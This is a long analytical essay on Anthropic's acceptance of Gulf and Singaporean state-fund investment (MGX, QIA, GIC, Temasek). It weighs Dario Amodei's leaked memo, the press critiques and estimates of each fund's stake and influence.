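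Suppose Anthropic's policy staff have drafted a paper attacking a new data centre in Abu Dhabi, and its finance staff are about to meet an Abu Dhabi fund. Even if no one at the fund mentions the paper, somebody at Anthropic may suggest publishing it next month or making it about China, and may honestly believe that the timing is better. The prospect of the fund's money would then have influenced Anthropic without any request that Amodei could have refused. Anthropic was more exposed to this than most companies because it had been lobbying against something that Gulf governments very much wanted.

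Anthropic's ability to hold firm also depended on how much it needed a given investor. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy asked whether Washington had leverage and used it to reduce the risk, and the same test works for a company. In a round with more demand than shares, as Series G seems to have been, Anthropic could lose any one fund with little effect. In a bad year, it might have to either accept a state fund's conditions or cut its spending on compute. Amodei couldn't have known in July 2025 which situation the company would face. Kurko wrote at the time that Anthropic might find it hard to keep up its standards without falling behind its competitors.

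This means that even if the investors made no improper demands, that would be weak evidence that they had no influence. It does not show that Anthropic gave in to anyone.

### Doing the thing one wanted to ban

Amodei's last step was to answer the charge of hypocrisy in advance. He is right in the abstract, as a made-up example with two AI companies shows. Each company can take Gulf money or refuse it, and each scores every outcome on both its own success and its view of what is good for the world. The first number in each cell is Company A's score and the second is Company B's.

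| | B refuses | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A takes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each company scores 3 if both refuse the money and 2 if both take it. Company A should therefore support a ban, which would move both companies from 2 to 3. If the ban fails and B takes the money, A scores 1 by refusing and 2 by taking it, so A takes it too. A's preferences are the same throughout, so it can consistently lobby for a ban and then take the money when the ban fails.

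The argument works in a real case only if the ban has failed for good, or at least for long enough to matter. Suppose that refusing the money preserves some chance *p* that the government restores the ban, and that taking it ends that chance. Refusing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, which is more than the 2 that A gets from taking the money whenever *p* is above one half. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but the example shows that a company can give up on a ban too early. Amodei wrote the memo less than ten weeks after Trump rescinded the diffusion rule. He might reasonably have judged that this administration would never restore it, though a later administration could.

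The argument for accepting also requires that refusing alone achieve little. If Gulf funds would have given the same money to OpenAI, Anthropic's refusal would have protected nobody. But refusing might still have set a useful example or made Anthropic's lobbying more believable. If A values that at more than one extra point, its score for refusing alone rises above 2 and it should refuse.

The company also has to keep supporting the ban, or it has changed sides. Its record on this is decent. In December 2025, after the first Gulf investment, Chhabra was still telling senators that access to chips was the most significant controllable factor in whether China's Communist Party could close the gap with the United States. In November 2026 Amodei was pressing Congress for legislation to strengthen export controls, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and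 delays Claude update* (2026). But Chhabra was talking about China, so the statement is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would still oppose a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

With these scores, A takes the money even when B refuses it, because 4 is better than 3. A sincerely supports the ban but shows no restraint without one. Amodei described a more reluctant company. Lowering A's score for being the only taker from 4 to 2.5 matches his description. A then refuses as long as B refuses (3 against 2.5) and takes the money once B does (2 against 1).

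Who moved first may help distinguish the two kinds of company. OpenAI had Emirati backing for Stargate six months before the memo, which fits Amodei's account. But Anthropic had let Mubadala buy nearly 3% of its shares ten months before Stargate, although Anthropic had not arranged the sale.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what "the thing" was. Anthropic had lobbied for limits on chip exports and on large foreign data centres. Its policy papers from that spring did not, it seems, ask the government to stop AI companies from taking Gulf investment, so no such ban ever failed. Amodei could mean one of two things:

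- If "the thing" is putting large data centres in the Gulf, Anthropic argued against it, lost, and then did not do it. It has no inconsistency to explain, and the whole case for taking the money rests on the distinction between money and the supply chain.
- If "the thing" is getting closer to the Gulf in general, Anthropic did do some of it, and the argument applies. But then it applies to too much. Amodei thought that most of his rivals were comfortable with training their largest models in the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could have trained Claude in Abu Dhabi, which was exactly what he wanted to avoid.

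So the consistency argument is either unnecessary or much too permissive. It is a fair reply to the claim that a company may never do what it wanted to forbid, but it shouldn't be used for anything more.

In particular, it doesn't excuse harm to people who are not players in the game, such as Emirati dissidents, or accepting worse terms than necessary. It also doesn't excuse keeping quiet, because a company that does what it has campaigned against owes the public an explanation. Anthropic named its Gulf investors when it announced its rounds, but the public learned why it wanted them only through a leak.

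### The reactions

Press coverage in July 2025 focused mostly on hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the memo with the 2024 essay's line about democracies setting the terms. Kurko called it an about-face. Tangermann wrote the harshest piece, *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*. He pointed out that Anthropic had based part of Claude's "constitution", the written principles it trains the model to follow, on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He contrasted this with the Emirati royal family's record, which he said included detaining prisoners of conscience and torturing immigrant workers.

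Amodei had expected this. He warned staff of a "comms headache" and described the media and other outsiders as always looking for hypocrisy while being "very stupid" about the substance. That was unwise to put in writing and not quite fair. Some of the coverage did skip over the supply-chain distinction, which Tangermann dismissed as an attempt to twist the narrative. But one can accept that selling shares to Gulf investors is much safer than building data centres in the Gulf and still agree with him that a company shouldn't train its product on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and then partner with governments that ignore it.

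Anthropic's spokesperson gave WIRED a statement that repeated part of the memo in more diplomatic language. It said the company believed the supply chain for frontier models should be on American soil, and that it would serve customers in the Middle East and elsewhere under its usage policy. The statement covered where Anthropic would build and sell AI, but did little to explain why Gulf governments should be shareholders.

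A stronger form of the criticism came in June 2026, after Abu Dhabi's MGX had invested in both Series G and Series H. A month earlier, Anthropic had argued in a policy paper that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) noted that the paper did not mention the company's part-owner in Abu Dhabi. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Emirates resemble China in their extensive use of AI surveillance. He concluded that Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments looked more like a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy, even though he broadly agrees with the company about restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic declined to comment.

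Tokson's conclusion depends on why one objects to authoritarian AI. If the worry is that a hostile state might overpower the democracies, China and the Emirates are very different cases, and a small Emirati shareholding is no great concern. If the worry is how such governments treat their own people, the two are much more alike. The 2024 essay gave both reasons. In the published parts of the memo, Amodei defended the Gulf investment almost entirely on the first, treating military dominance and leverage over democracies as the dangers. He addressed the second only with the acceptable use policy. This is a real retreat from the essay, though not the cynicism Tokson suspected.

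### What Amodei committed Anthropic to

Amodei wrote the memo to employees and made no formal promises to the public. But he described the kind of investment he would accept and the things he would refuse specifically enough for outsiders to check at least some of it later. His consistency argument implies the last line of the table, but he is not known to have written it.

| Commitment | What would break it |
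|---|---|
| Gulf investment stays "purely financial" | A Gulf fund gets a board or observer seat, or access to models or technology that ordinary investors don't have |
| No data centres in the Middle East | Anthropic builds one there, or trains its models in somebody else's |
| The acceptable use policy applies in the Gulf | Anthropic exempts a Gulf government from its rules, for example those on surveillance |
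| Anthropic refuses conditions and holds firm | It accepts an investment that depends on a data centre, a supply deal or a change in its policy positions |
| Anthropic still supports the limits it lost | It drops its opposition to large Gulf data centres, or stops mentioning it |

The second line is slightly stricter than Amodei's wording, which covers only building data centres. But renting one would raise the same danger, because a Gulf government would still hold the chips. This line is also the easiest to check, because a large data centre is hard to hide. The commitment to hold firm is the hardest to check, because Anthropic could refuse or grant a request in private without leaving a public trace.

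These commitments became relevant just over six weeks after the memo, when Anthropic announced its Series F, with Qatar's fund among the investors.

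## The Gulf funds: MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority

Qatar was the first Gulf government to buy new shares directly from Anthropic. It did so through QIA, which invests on behalf of the State of Qatar, according to w.media's *QIA invests in Anthropic as part of US$ 13 billion fundraise* (2025). Most of the money comes from natural gas. The emir appoints the fund's board, and in 2023 he chose the governor of the central bank to chair it. QIA rarely publishes the value of its assets, and estimates vary. Bloomberg used $524 billion in September 2025. Maceda, in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic’s $13bln fundraise*, put it at around $557 billion the same week, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* gave more than $580 billion in 2026.

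QIA (2025) announced its first investment in Anthropic on 2 September 2025, the day Anthropic announced its Series F, but did not disclose the sum. Anthropic named QIA as a significant investor. QIA's statement quoted Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, on growing customer demand, and mentioned no conditions on either side.

QIA invested again in Series G. QIA (2026) described itself as a long-term investor offering "patient capital", meaning money its owner doesn't need back soon. Many funds say this, but it is more believable from a state funded by gas exports than from a venture firm whose clients expect their money back within about ten years.

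Anthropic did not list QIA among the significant investors in Series H, but QIA (2026) announced on the same day that it had increased its investment, for the third round running. A state fund can therefore buy shares in an Anthropic round without appearing in the announcement. The most likely explanation for the omission is that QIA's contribution was too small to count as significant in a $65 billion round.

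Anthropic is one of Qatar's several AI investments. QIA took part in the $20 billion round that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, closed in January 2026. A month earlier, QIA's AI subsidiary, Qai, agreed to a $20 billion data-centre venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield, which later bought Anthropic shares in Series H. So Qatar also wants computing power at home, though on a smaller scale than Abu Dhabi. Critics of Anthropic's investors have focused less on Qatar than on Abu Dhabi, probably because Qatar has no company with G42's history.

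### MGX and G42

MGX is younger than Anthropic and much more specialised than QIA. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s 2nd board meeting of 2025* records that the emirate's council for AI and advanced technology set it up in March 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, the state investment company that had bought FTX's Anthropic shares, and G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company.

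Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs MGX. He is the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the president. Another brother, Sheikh Mansour, chairs Mubadala. Tahnoon also chairs G42, whose board has largely the same members as MGX's. The table combines the official accounts of an MGX board meeting (Sharjah 24, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026*, 2026) and G42's year-end meeting (Abu Dhabi Media Office, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*).

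| Person | MGX | G42 | Other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon | Chair | Chair | UAE national security adviser |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Director | Director | Chief executive of Mubadala |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Director | Director | Head of Abu Dhabi's finance department |
| Peng Xiao | Director | Director | Chief executive of G42 |
| Martin Edelman | Director | Director | American lawyer |
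| Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi | Director | | Chief executive of MGX |
| Brad Smith | | Director | President of Microsoft |
| Egon Durban | | Director | Co-chief executive of the US firm Silver Lake |

Five of MGX's six directors therefore also sit on G42's board. This matters for Amodei's idea of a "purely financial" investor, because when MGX's directors hear how Anthropic is doing, G42's directors and the UAE's national security adviser may hear it at the same time, without anyone passing it on. The table also shows that G42 is not simply a foreign rival. Microsoft, which also invested in Series G, owns a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president sits on G42's board.

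MGX also invests other people's money. On 1 July 2026 it announced that it had closed its first fund at $49 billion, with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). Dina (2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*) lists regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and other large institutions among the investors, and thinks MGX now looks more like a global asset manager than a traditional Gulf fund.

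If MGX holds some of its Anthropic shares in that fund, part of the profit could belong to clients such as retired teachers abroad or Gulf governments that Anthropic never dealt with. MGX has not disclosed which of its vehicles holds the shares. Abu Dhabi would have the same say over them either way, because a fund's manager, rather than its clients, usually decides what to do with its shares.

### Backing every side

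MGX has invested in three competing developers: Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. It joined the same xAI round as QIA. It also co-led OpenAI's latest round, of $122 billion, its fifth follow-on investment in the company according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). After Series H, Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) judged that the UAE had more exposure to the AI race through private companies than any other Gulf state. EnterpriseAM compared MGX's approach to the UAE's foreign policy of being a neutral partner to everyone.

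MGX also invests in the data centres that AI companies use. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025) mentions the purchase, with partners, of the American operator Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, and a stake in Khazna, which is helping to build Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi data-centre cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI and others. As of May 2026, MGX expected its portfolio companies to have contracts for more than eight gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year.

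So MGX would do well if Anthropic won, if OpenAI won, or if both spent enormous sums on data centres and made little profit. MGX is therefore unlikely to push Anthropic to beat OpenAI regardless of the consequences, which is mildly reassuring. But it also means that Anthropic has an owner in common with its rivals, and that MGX has a direct interest in governments allowing large data centres in Abu Dhabi, which Anthropic had lobbied to limit.

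### When MGX first bought Anthropic shares

MGX's first purchase of Anthropic shares is harder to date than QIA's. The public evidence runs as follows.

- In September 2025 MGX's board reviewed recent deals involving OpenAI, the chip company Altera and the software company Databricks. The official account does not mention Anthropic.
- In October 2025 Amodei met MGX's chief executive on a tour of the Middle East, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025). One source called the talks preliminary.
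- On 12 December 2025 MGX's board discussed its partnerships with companies such as OpenAI, xAI and Databricks, again with no mention of Anthropic.
- On 10 February 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that MGX was about to invest, "adding to its commitment" to Anthropic.
- On 27 February 2026 the official account of MGX's next board meeting called its part in Series G a follow-on investment, meaning that it already owned some of the company.

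MGX therefore held shares before Series G, but nobody had announced a purchase. EnterpriseAM wrote in February that QIA had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer until then. MGX's shares may have come from Mubadala, which bought the FTX shares in the same month that it helped to found MGX and could have passed them on at any time afterwards. UAE Perspectives, a page that promotes the Emirates to Americans, says that MGX's investment builds on the one Mubadala made in 2024.

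The size of MGX's profit suggests that it did. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the close on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's first day of trading. The closing price was $97.17. Where the gain could have come from depends on how much each purchase had grown by then.

Anthropic changed its number of shares before the listing, so early share prices can't be compared directly with $97.17. The comparison between Series H and the listing therefore uses the value of the whole company. Anthropic was worth $965 billion after Series H in May and $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83. About $107 billion of that was new money, so the existing shares were worth about $1,393 billion, or 1.44 times their value in May. They rose 17% on the first day, to 1.69 times their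 May value. For purchases before Series H, this figure is multiplied by the earlier growth. By Series H, a Series G share was worth 2.27 times its original price, based on the prices Forge lists, and a share from the FTX sale was worth 19.6 times its original price, having risen from $30.00 to $589.01. The Series F figure uses company valuations for growth up to Series G and share prices from Series G to Series H.

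| Purchase | Approximate value of each $1 at the close on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| FTX sale, March 2024 | $33 |
| Series F, September 2025 | $7 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $3.80 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $1.70 |
| Initial public offering, November 2026 | $1.17 |

These numbers are a bit too high because they exclude some of the shares Anthropic issued to employees and others. They are still accurate enough for this purpose.

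Suppose first that MGX didn't have the FTX shares. Bloomberg's sources expected it to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Series G, but even $1 billion would have gained only $2.8 billion. To make the other $17 billion on Series H, where each dollar earned about 70 cents, MGX would have needed to invest about $25 billion. That is half of the round, excluding the $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, and MGX was neither a lead nor a co-lead. Alternatively, MGX could have made the whole gain by investing about $7 billion in Series G, but that is nearly a quarter of the round and several times what each of the two leads was expected to invest.

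If MGX did have them, Mubadala's $500 million would have grown to about $16.5 billion, a gain of $16 billion. Investments of $700 million in Series G and $3 billion in Series H would roughly account for the remaining $4 billion. Both are reasonable sums for an investor of MGX's size.

A third possibility is that MGX quietly bought shares from employees or other holders in late 2025. At roughly the Series F price, this would have cost around $3 billion, and MGX's board would probably have mentioned a purchase of that size in December. The transfer from Mubadala is therefore the most likely explanation, although neither company has confirmed it, and the spokesperson could also have been counting shares that Mubadala still holds. If the transfer took place, Mubadala's and MGX's stakes are mostly the same shares, and adding them together would count those shares twice.

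The same spokesperson said that investing over several rounds had helped MGX keep an attractive average entry valuation. This is also consistent with MGX having first invested before February 2026, at a lower valuation. If it had first invested that month, at $380 billion, and kept buying at higher prices, each later purchase would have raised its average.

### How large the Gulf stakes are

MGX's $20 billion gain implies that it owned at least about 1.1% of Anthropic. Its stake must have been worth more than the gain, because MGX also paid something for it. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close on 19 November, and $20 billion is 1.14% of that, or 1.11% of the fully diluted value of just under $1.8 trillion. If MGX paid about $4 billion in total, as in the example above, its stake was worth $24 billion, or nearly 1.4% of the company.

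According to Varghese, MGX also bought shares in the public offering. These shares could bring its stake above 1.4%, but no figure for the purchase is public. They would have added almost nothing to the first-day gain, since a billion dollars' worth would have earned $170 million.

A stake of a little over 1% would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic partners, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Few investors can afford even 1% of a company this valuable.

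Nobody can do the same calculation for QIA, because it has not published how much it invested or gained. The table gives some idea of what its stake could be worth. If, hypothetically, QIA had invested $500 million in Series F and in each of the next two rounds, it would have spent $1.5 billion and held a stake worth about $6.3 billion, or 0.36% of the company. QIA would have had to invest far more than this to match MGX.

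At least one private Emirati investor has also done well. Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, bought Anthropic shares from FTX for $50 million in 2024 and now values them at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. That is nearly twice what the table implies, so he may have bought more shares or overestimated their value. His money is private, although the Gulf's richest businessmen usually have close ties to its rulers.

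These profits are larger than seemed likely in July 2025. A gain of $20 billion is about 5% of the $385 billion that Mubadala manages, so it is no longer negligible even for Abu Dhabi. This strengthens the case of someone who objects to making dictators richer, although the emirate's rulers could already afford anything the gain would buy.

### The Intercept's critique

The Intercept made the critics' case most fully in a June 2026 article on Anthropic's silence about its part-owner in Abu Dhabi. The article criticised a policy paper Anthropic had published in May, which warned of an era of "authoritarian AI" if democracies failed to stay ahead. Anthropic took its examples from China, writing that the government there already used AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack other countries, strengthen its army and control ethnic minorities. The Intercept said the company seldom acknowledged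 its Emirati shareholder in public, and took this double standard as evidence that Anthropic was as calculating as any of its competitors.

The timing made it worse, because Anthropic published the paper in May and announced on the 28th of that month that MGX had bought more shares.

The Intercept also tied Tahnoon and G42 to surveillance. The best-known evidence is ToTok, a free messaging app that became popular in the Emirates, where the government blocks calls on most rival apps. In December 2019 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government used ToTok to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The Associated Press then found company records listing G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder. Peng Xiao, who now sits on both boards, previously ran a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati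 cybersecurity company that employed former American intelligence staff.

ToTok's co-founder denied that the app spied on anyone, and the UAE's telecoms regulator answered that Emirati law prohibits unlawful interception. The regulator's answer is not very comforting, because the people accused of listening also write the law and could make their interception lawful.

G42 has done more to answer the other charge against it, that it was too close to China. In December 2023 Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides, and the company later sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper by American scholars who visited the country that year, calls the UAE a critical test case for dealing with ambitious countries that want good relations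 with both Washington and Beijing. The UAE embassy helped arrange some of the scholars' meetings. These changes reduce the risk that technology leaks to China, but they don't protect Emiratis whose government reads their messages.

Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, so its defence has to be drawn from earlier statements, mostly the leaked memo. Those statements defend the shareholding fairly well, but they don't justify leaving it out of the paper, an omission that invited The Intercept's article. Anthropic could have added a paragraph saying that Abu Dhabi owned a small stake with no control, and explaining why it thought this acceptable. Readers might have disagreed, but they could have judged the paper knowing about the stake.

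The critique makes a weaker case that the stake does harm. The ToTok evidence doesn't suggest that owning Anthropic shares helps anyone build a surveillance app, and an Emirati agency that wanted to misuse Claude would face the same usage policy whether or not MGX was a shareholder. The evidence on G42 is about the character of the people who own the shares, which matters if they gain influence over Anthropic or learn things from it that outsiders don't. It also matters to anyone who thinks a company should choose its owners partly by how they behave, a common view even about much less important businesses.

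### The case for accepting the money

The best argument for taking the Gulf money is that Abu Dhabi was going to invest in AI anyway. MGX had backed OpenAI before it co-led a round in Anthropic. It had tens of billions of dollars to spend and raised $4 billion more than its target. If Anthropic had refused, MGX would still have owned parts of OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic would have gone without money that those rivals had. The argument that refusing would have been futile is fair, but MGX's wealth weakens it slightly, because the fund could afford to back everyone, so investing in Anthropic or OpenAI didn't have to mean less money for the other.

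Another argument for MGX's investment is that it gives Abu Dhabi a reason to want American AI companies to succeed. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers because it wanted American chips and partners. A government with $20 billion of profit in Anthropic has a bit more to lose by helping a Chinese competitor or letting someone steal Claude. Washington also seems comfortable with MGX as an owner, since MGX took part in the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States, which was set up to keep American users' data away from a foreign government. But a stake worth about 1% of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth is a weak tie, much weaker than access to American chips.

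Finally, if the FTX shares did go to MGX, Abu Dhabi was already a substantial shareholder when Amodei wrote his memo. By refusing MGX in Series G, Anthropic would have lost the fund's goodwill and still had it as a shareholder, with a stake of perhaps 1% instead of 1.4%.

But by the estimate above, about four-fifths of MGX's gain came from shares that the FTX estate had sold, and that sale gave Anthropic no money for chips. Anthropic's need for capital can therefore justify only the rest of the gain.

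### Did Anthropic need it?

Amodei's main reason for taking Gulf capital was that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without it. This prediction could be checked by the end of 2026, and it looks wrong.

Demand for Series G was strong enough for Anthropic to enlarge the round without raising the price. MGX was expected to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars, at most about 3% of the $30 billion total, and other investors would almost certainly have replaced that money. Three months later Anthropic raised $65 billion, including $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. In November it received orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer in its IPO, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Varghese's paper, Gulf News.

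Orders for a popular IPO exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order request more than they want. But seven times $81.3 billion is $569 billion. Even if four-fifths of that was padding, the remaining $114 billion would have covered the whole offering.

The most direct evidence is the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz found in the October filing. If the two Gulf funds had supplied $10 billion of this, which is probably too high, Anthropic would still have had $121 billion without them and a business that brought in more cash than it spent. In that sense, it had not yet used the Gulf money.

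The Gulf money was small compared with the $131 billion Anthropic had, and smaller still compared with the about $800 billion of computing power it had promised to buy. More cash was useful because $131 billion would cover only a small part of those purchases, and because suppliers who sign contracts for years ahead want to see that the customer can pay, even if the cash is never spent. But this hardly helps the argument for these particular investors, since their $10 billion was only 1.25% of the $800 billion.

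None of this shows that Amodei was careless in July 2025. Anthropic's latest round then, in March, had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025). In *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, Faisal (2026) describes how strange that valuation looked to investors who paid it. Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks before, which made many investors wonder whether expensive American developers had any lasting advantage. The venture firm Notable Capital had not invested at a valuation anywhere near as high in 25 years.

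The whole market for AI investment was also much smaller in 2025. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). That puts the 2025 total at a little over $200 billion, so the $100 billion that Amodei saw in the Middle East equaled almost half of everything investors gave AI companies in the year he was writing. He expected to need tens of billions, and Anthropic's main competitor already had Emirati backing, so he had good reason to think American investors might not be enough.

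But Anthropic made the decision again each time it let a Gulf fund into a round, and it knew more each time.

| Date | What Anthropic knew about other investors | Gulf funds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Its last round had raised $3.5 billion | Amodei decides to approach them |
| September 2025 | Investors had just agreed to put in $13 billion at three times the March valuation | QIA invests |
| February 2026 | Demand allowed it to enlarge the round at the same price | QIA invests, MGX co-leads |
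| May 2026 | It could raise $65 billion at more than twice the February valuation | Both invest again |
| November 2026 | IPO orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer | MGX buys more |

The argument from need is good in the first row and still reasonable in the second. By February 2026 it had become weak. Anthropic had reason to know, before it announced the round, that it could fill MGX's place, and a co-lead position is a good deal more than it had to offer. In May and November the argument had practically gone. (By November refusing would have meant less anyway. The banks running an IPO can choose who gets shares at the offering price, but once the shares trade on Nasdaq almost anyone can buy them the next morning.)

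Anthropic may also have kept the Gulf funds as insurance. If demand for AI shares collapsed, a company with $800 billion of commitments would want rich investors who could wait years for a return. It would be hard to ask Abu Dhabi for $20 billion in a crisis after turning down its money in a boom. This seems to be the strongest reason for letting MGX into the later rounds, and it makes financial sense. Unfortunately, it is also the situation Amodei had warned his staff about, in which a company stays on good terms with a government because it may want that government's money later.

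## The Singaporean funds: GIC and Temasek

GIC, a Singaporean state fund, led Series G with Coatue, while Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of five co-leads. Yet critics of Anthropic's investors have written mostly about Abu Dhabi. That focus may be fair, because Singapore is a different sort of country. Critics may also have focused on Abu Dhabi because the parts of Amodei's leaked memo that WIRED published concern the Gulf.

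### Two funds with one owner

Singapore's government owns both GIC and Temasek. GIC, founded in 1981, is a fund manager whose only client is the government. Its *Our Governance* explains that GIC doesn't own the assets it manages. The Ministry of Finance gives it the foreign reserves to invest, with a mandate that sets the objective, time horizon and acceptable risk. Temasek, by contrast, is an investment company that owns its assets and issues its own bonds. Its only shareholder is the Minister for Finance, an office that Singaporean law treats as a corporation, so the shares don't have to be transferred when a new minister takes over.

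The government appoints the directors of both funds, and the constitution requires the president's approval. Singaporeans elect the president directly, and GIC describes the office as independent of the government. In practice, the same small group has run these institutions. Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister until 2024, was GIC's chairman when it first bought Anthropic shares, and Lawrence Wong, who succeeded him as prime minister, was deputy chairman. Lee's wife, Ho Ching, ran Temasek until 2021. Temasek's chairman since October 2025 is Teo Chee Hean, a former deputy prime minister, and the president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, used to be GIC's deputy chairman.

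Temasek publishes more about itself than GIC does. Its portfolio was worth S$518 billion (about US$400 billion) in the last financial year, according to The Standard's *Temasek targets big jump in AI investments* (2026), and its annual review lists major investments. GIC does not publish the total it manages, but outside estimates put the total at many hundreds of billions of dollars. The main figure GIC publishes is its 20-year average return after inflation, which was 3.4% a year as of March 2026.

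The government also describes its role in the two funds' investments slightly differently. In January 2026 the minister Jeffrey Siow said that the government does not intervene in Temasek's individual investments, according to The Star's *Singapore defends GIC, Temasek returns as reasonable* (2026). About GIC, he said only that the government works with its board to make sure the fund meets its mandate. GIC says it leaves investment strategy to its management. Nothing suggests that a minister chose Anthropic. But because a serving prime minister sits on GIC's board, the fund's separation from the government depends more on habit than on structure.

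### GIC's three rounds

GIC joined Series F in September 2025, led Series G in February 2026, and was one of six co-leads of Series H that May. EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats figures that Bloomberg reported and CNA picked up: GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion over the three rounds, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the IPO price and around $17.6 billion by the end of the first day's trading. The IPO valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so GIC owned about 1%.

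MGX probably owns slightly more of Anthropic than GIC does, between 1.1% and 1.4% by the estimate above, but most of its shares seem to have come from the FTX sale. GIC bought in Anthropic's own rounds, so its $4.5 billion went to the company. That is about 4% of the $108 billion Anthropic raised in Series F, G and H. GIC may well have supplied more of Anthropic's cash than either Gulf fund, though other investors could have replaced that 4% fairly easily.

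We can also use the reported totals to guess how GIC divided its money among the three rounds. By the same method as for MGX, a dollar invested in Series F was worth about $6.25 at the offering price, a dollar in Series G about $3.27, and a dollar in Series H about $1.44. Stock News expected GIC to put about $1.5 billion into Series G. If it did, we can calculate its Series F and Series H investments from the totals.

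| Round | GIC's investment | Value at the offering price |
|---|---|---|
| Series F | $1.2 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Series G | $1.5 billion (reported in advance) | $4.9 billion |
| Series H | $1.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Total | $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |

The split is rough, and it would change if GIC invested more in Series G than the press expected. But on these numbers, half of the stake's value comes from Series F, which GIC neither led nor co-led. GIC would have supplied 9% of that round, compared with 5% of Series G, which it led.

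GIC's stated reasons for investing are commercial. In GIC's statement on Series G, Chris Emanuel, who heads its technology investing, cited Anthropic's leadership and technical depth. Choo Yong Cheen, its chief investment officer for private equity, called the company "the clear category leader in enterprise AI" and mentioned safety alongside performance and scale. GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government’s Portfolio for the Year 2025/26* names AI as a key area for investment and describes how GIC chooses AI companies. Any investor would give these reasons in a press release, so they reveal little about GIC's motives.

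GIC plans to keep its shares now that Anthropic is listed. Emanuel wrote on LinkedIn that an IPO is "just one moment in a company's journey". This fits what GIC calls its lifecycle approach, which is to invest in a company while it is private and stay invested after it lists. He gave no minimum period, so GIC could sell whenever the rules allow.

GIC has two other ties to Anthropic. It invested in a venture, announced in May 2026, that helps companies deploy Claude, according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GIC is also introducing Claude in its own offices. Both are ordinary business, and an investor in Anthropic might be expected to use its product.

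### What is known about Temasek's stake

Temasek has disclosed much less about its investment in Anthropic. Anthropic named it as a significant investor in Series G and Series H, but not in Series F. Temasek (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the year's investments by Temasek Global Investments, the arm that takes more risk in the hope of higher returns. Temasek gave no figure for the Anthropic stake.

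The Standard reports that AI companies make up 6% of Temasek's portfolio, and that Temasek wants to raise this to as much as 15% within five years. Six per cent of its US$400 billion portfolio is $24 billion, and Anthropic can be only part of that. Reaching 15% of a portfolio of the same size would require another $36 billion in AI holdings, although rising share prices could provide some of the increase.

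In the memo's terms, this gives Temasek soft power, because it has come close to promising future money to the whole industry at once.

### How Singapore compares with the Emirates and Qatar

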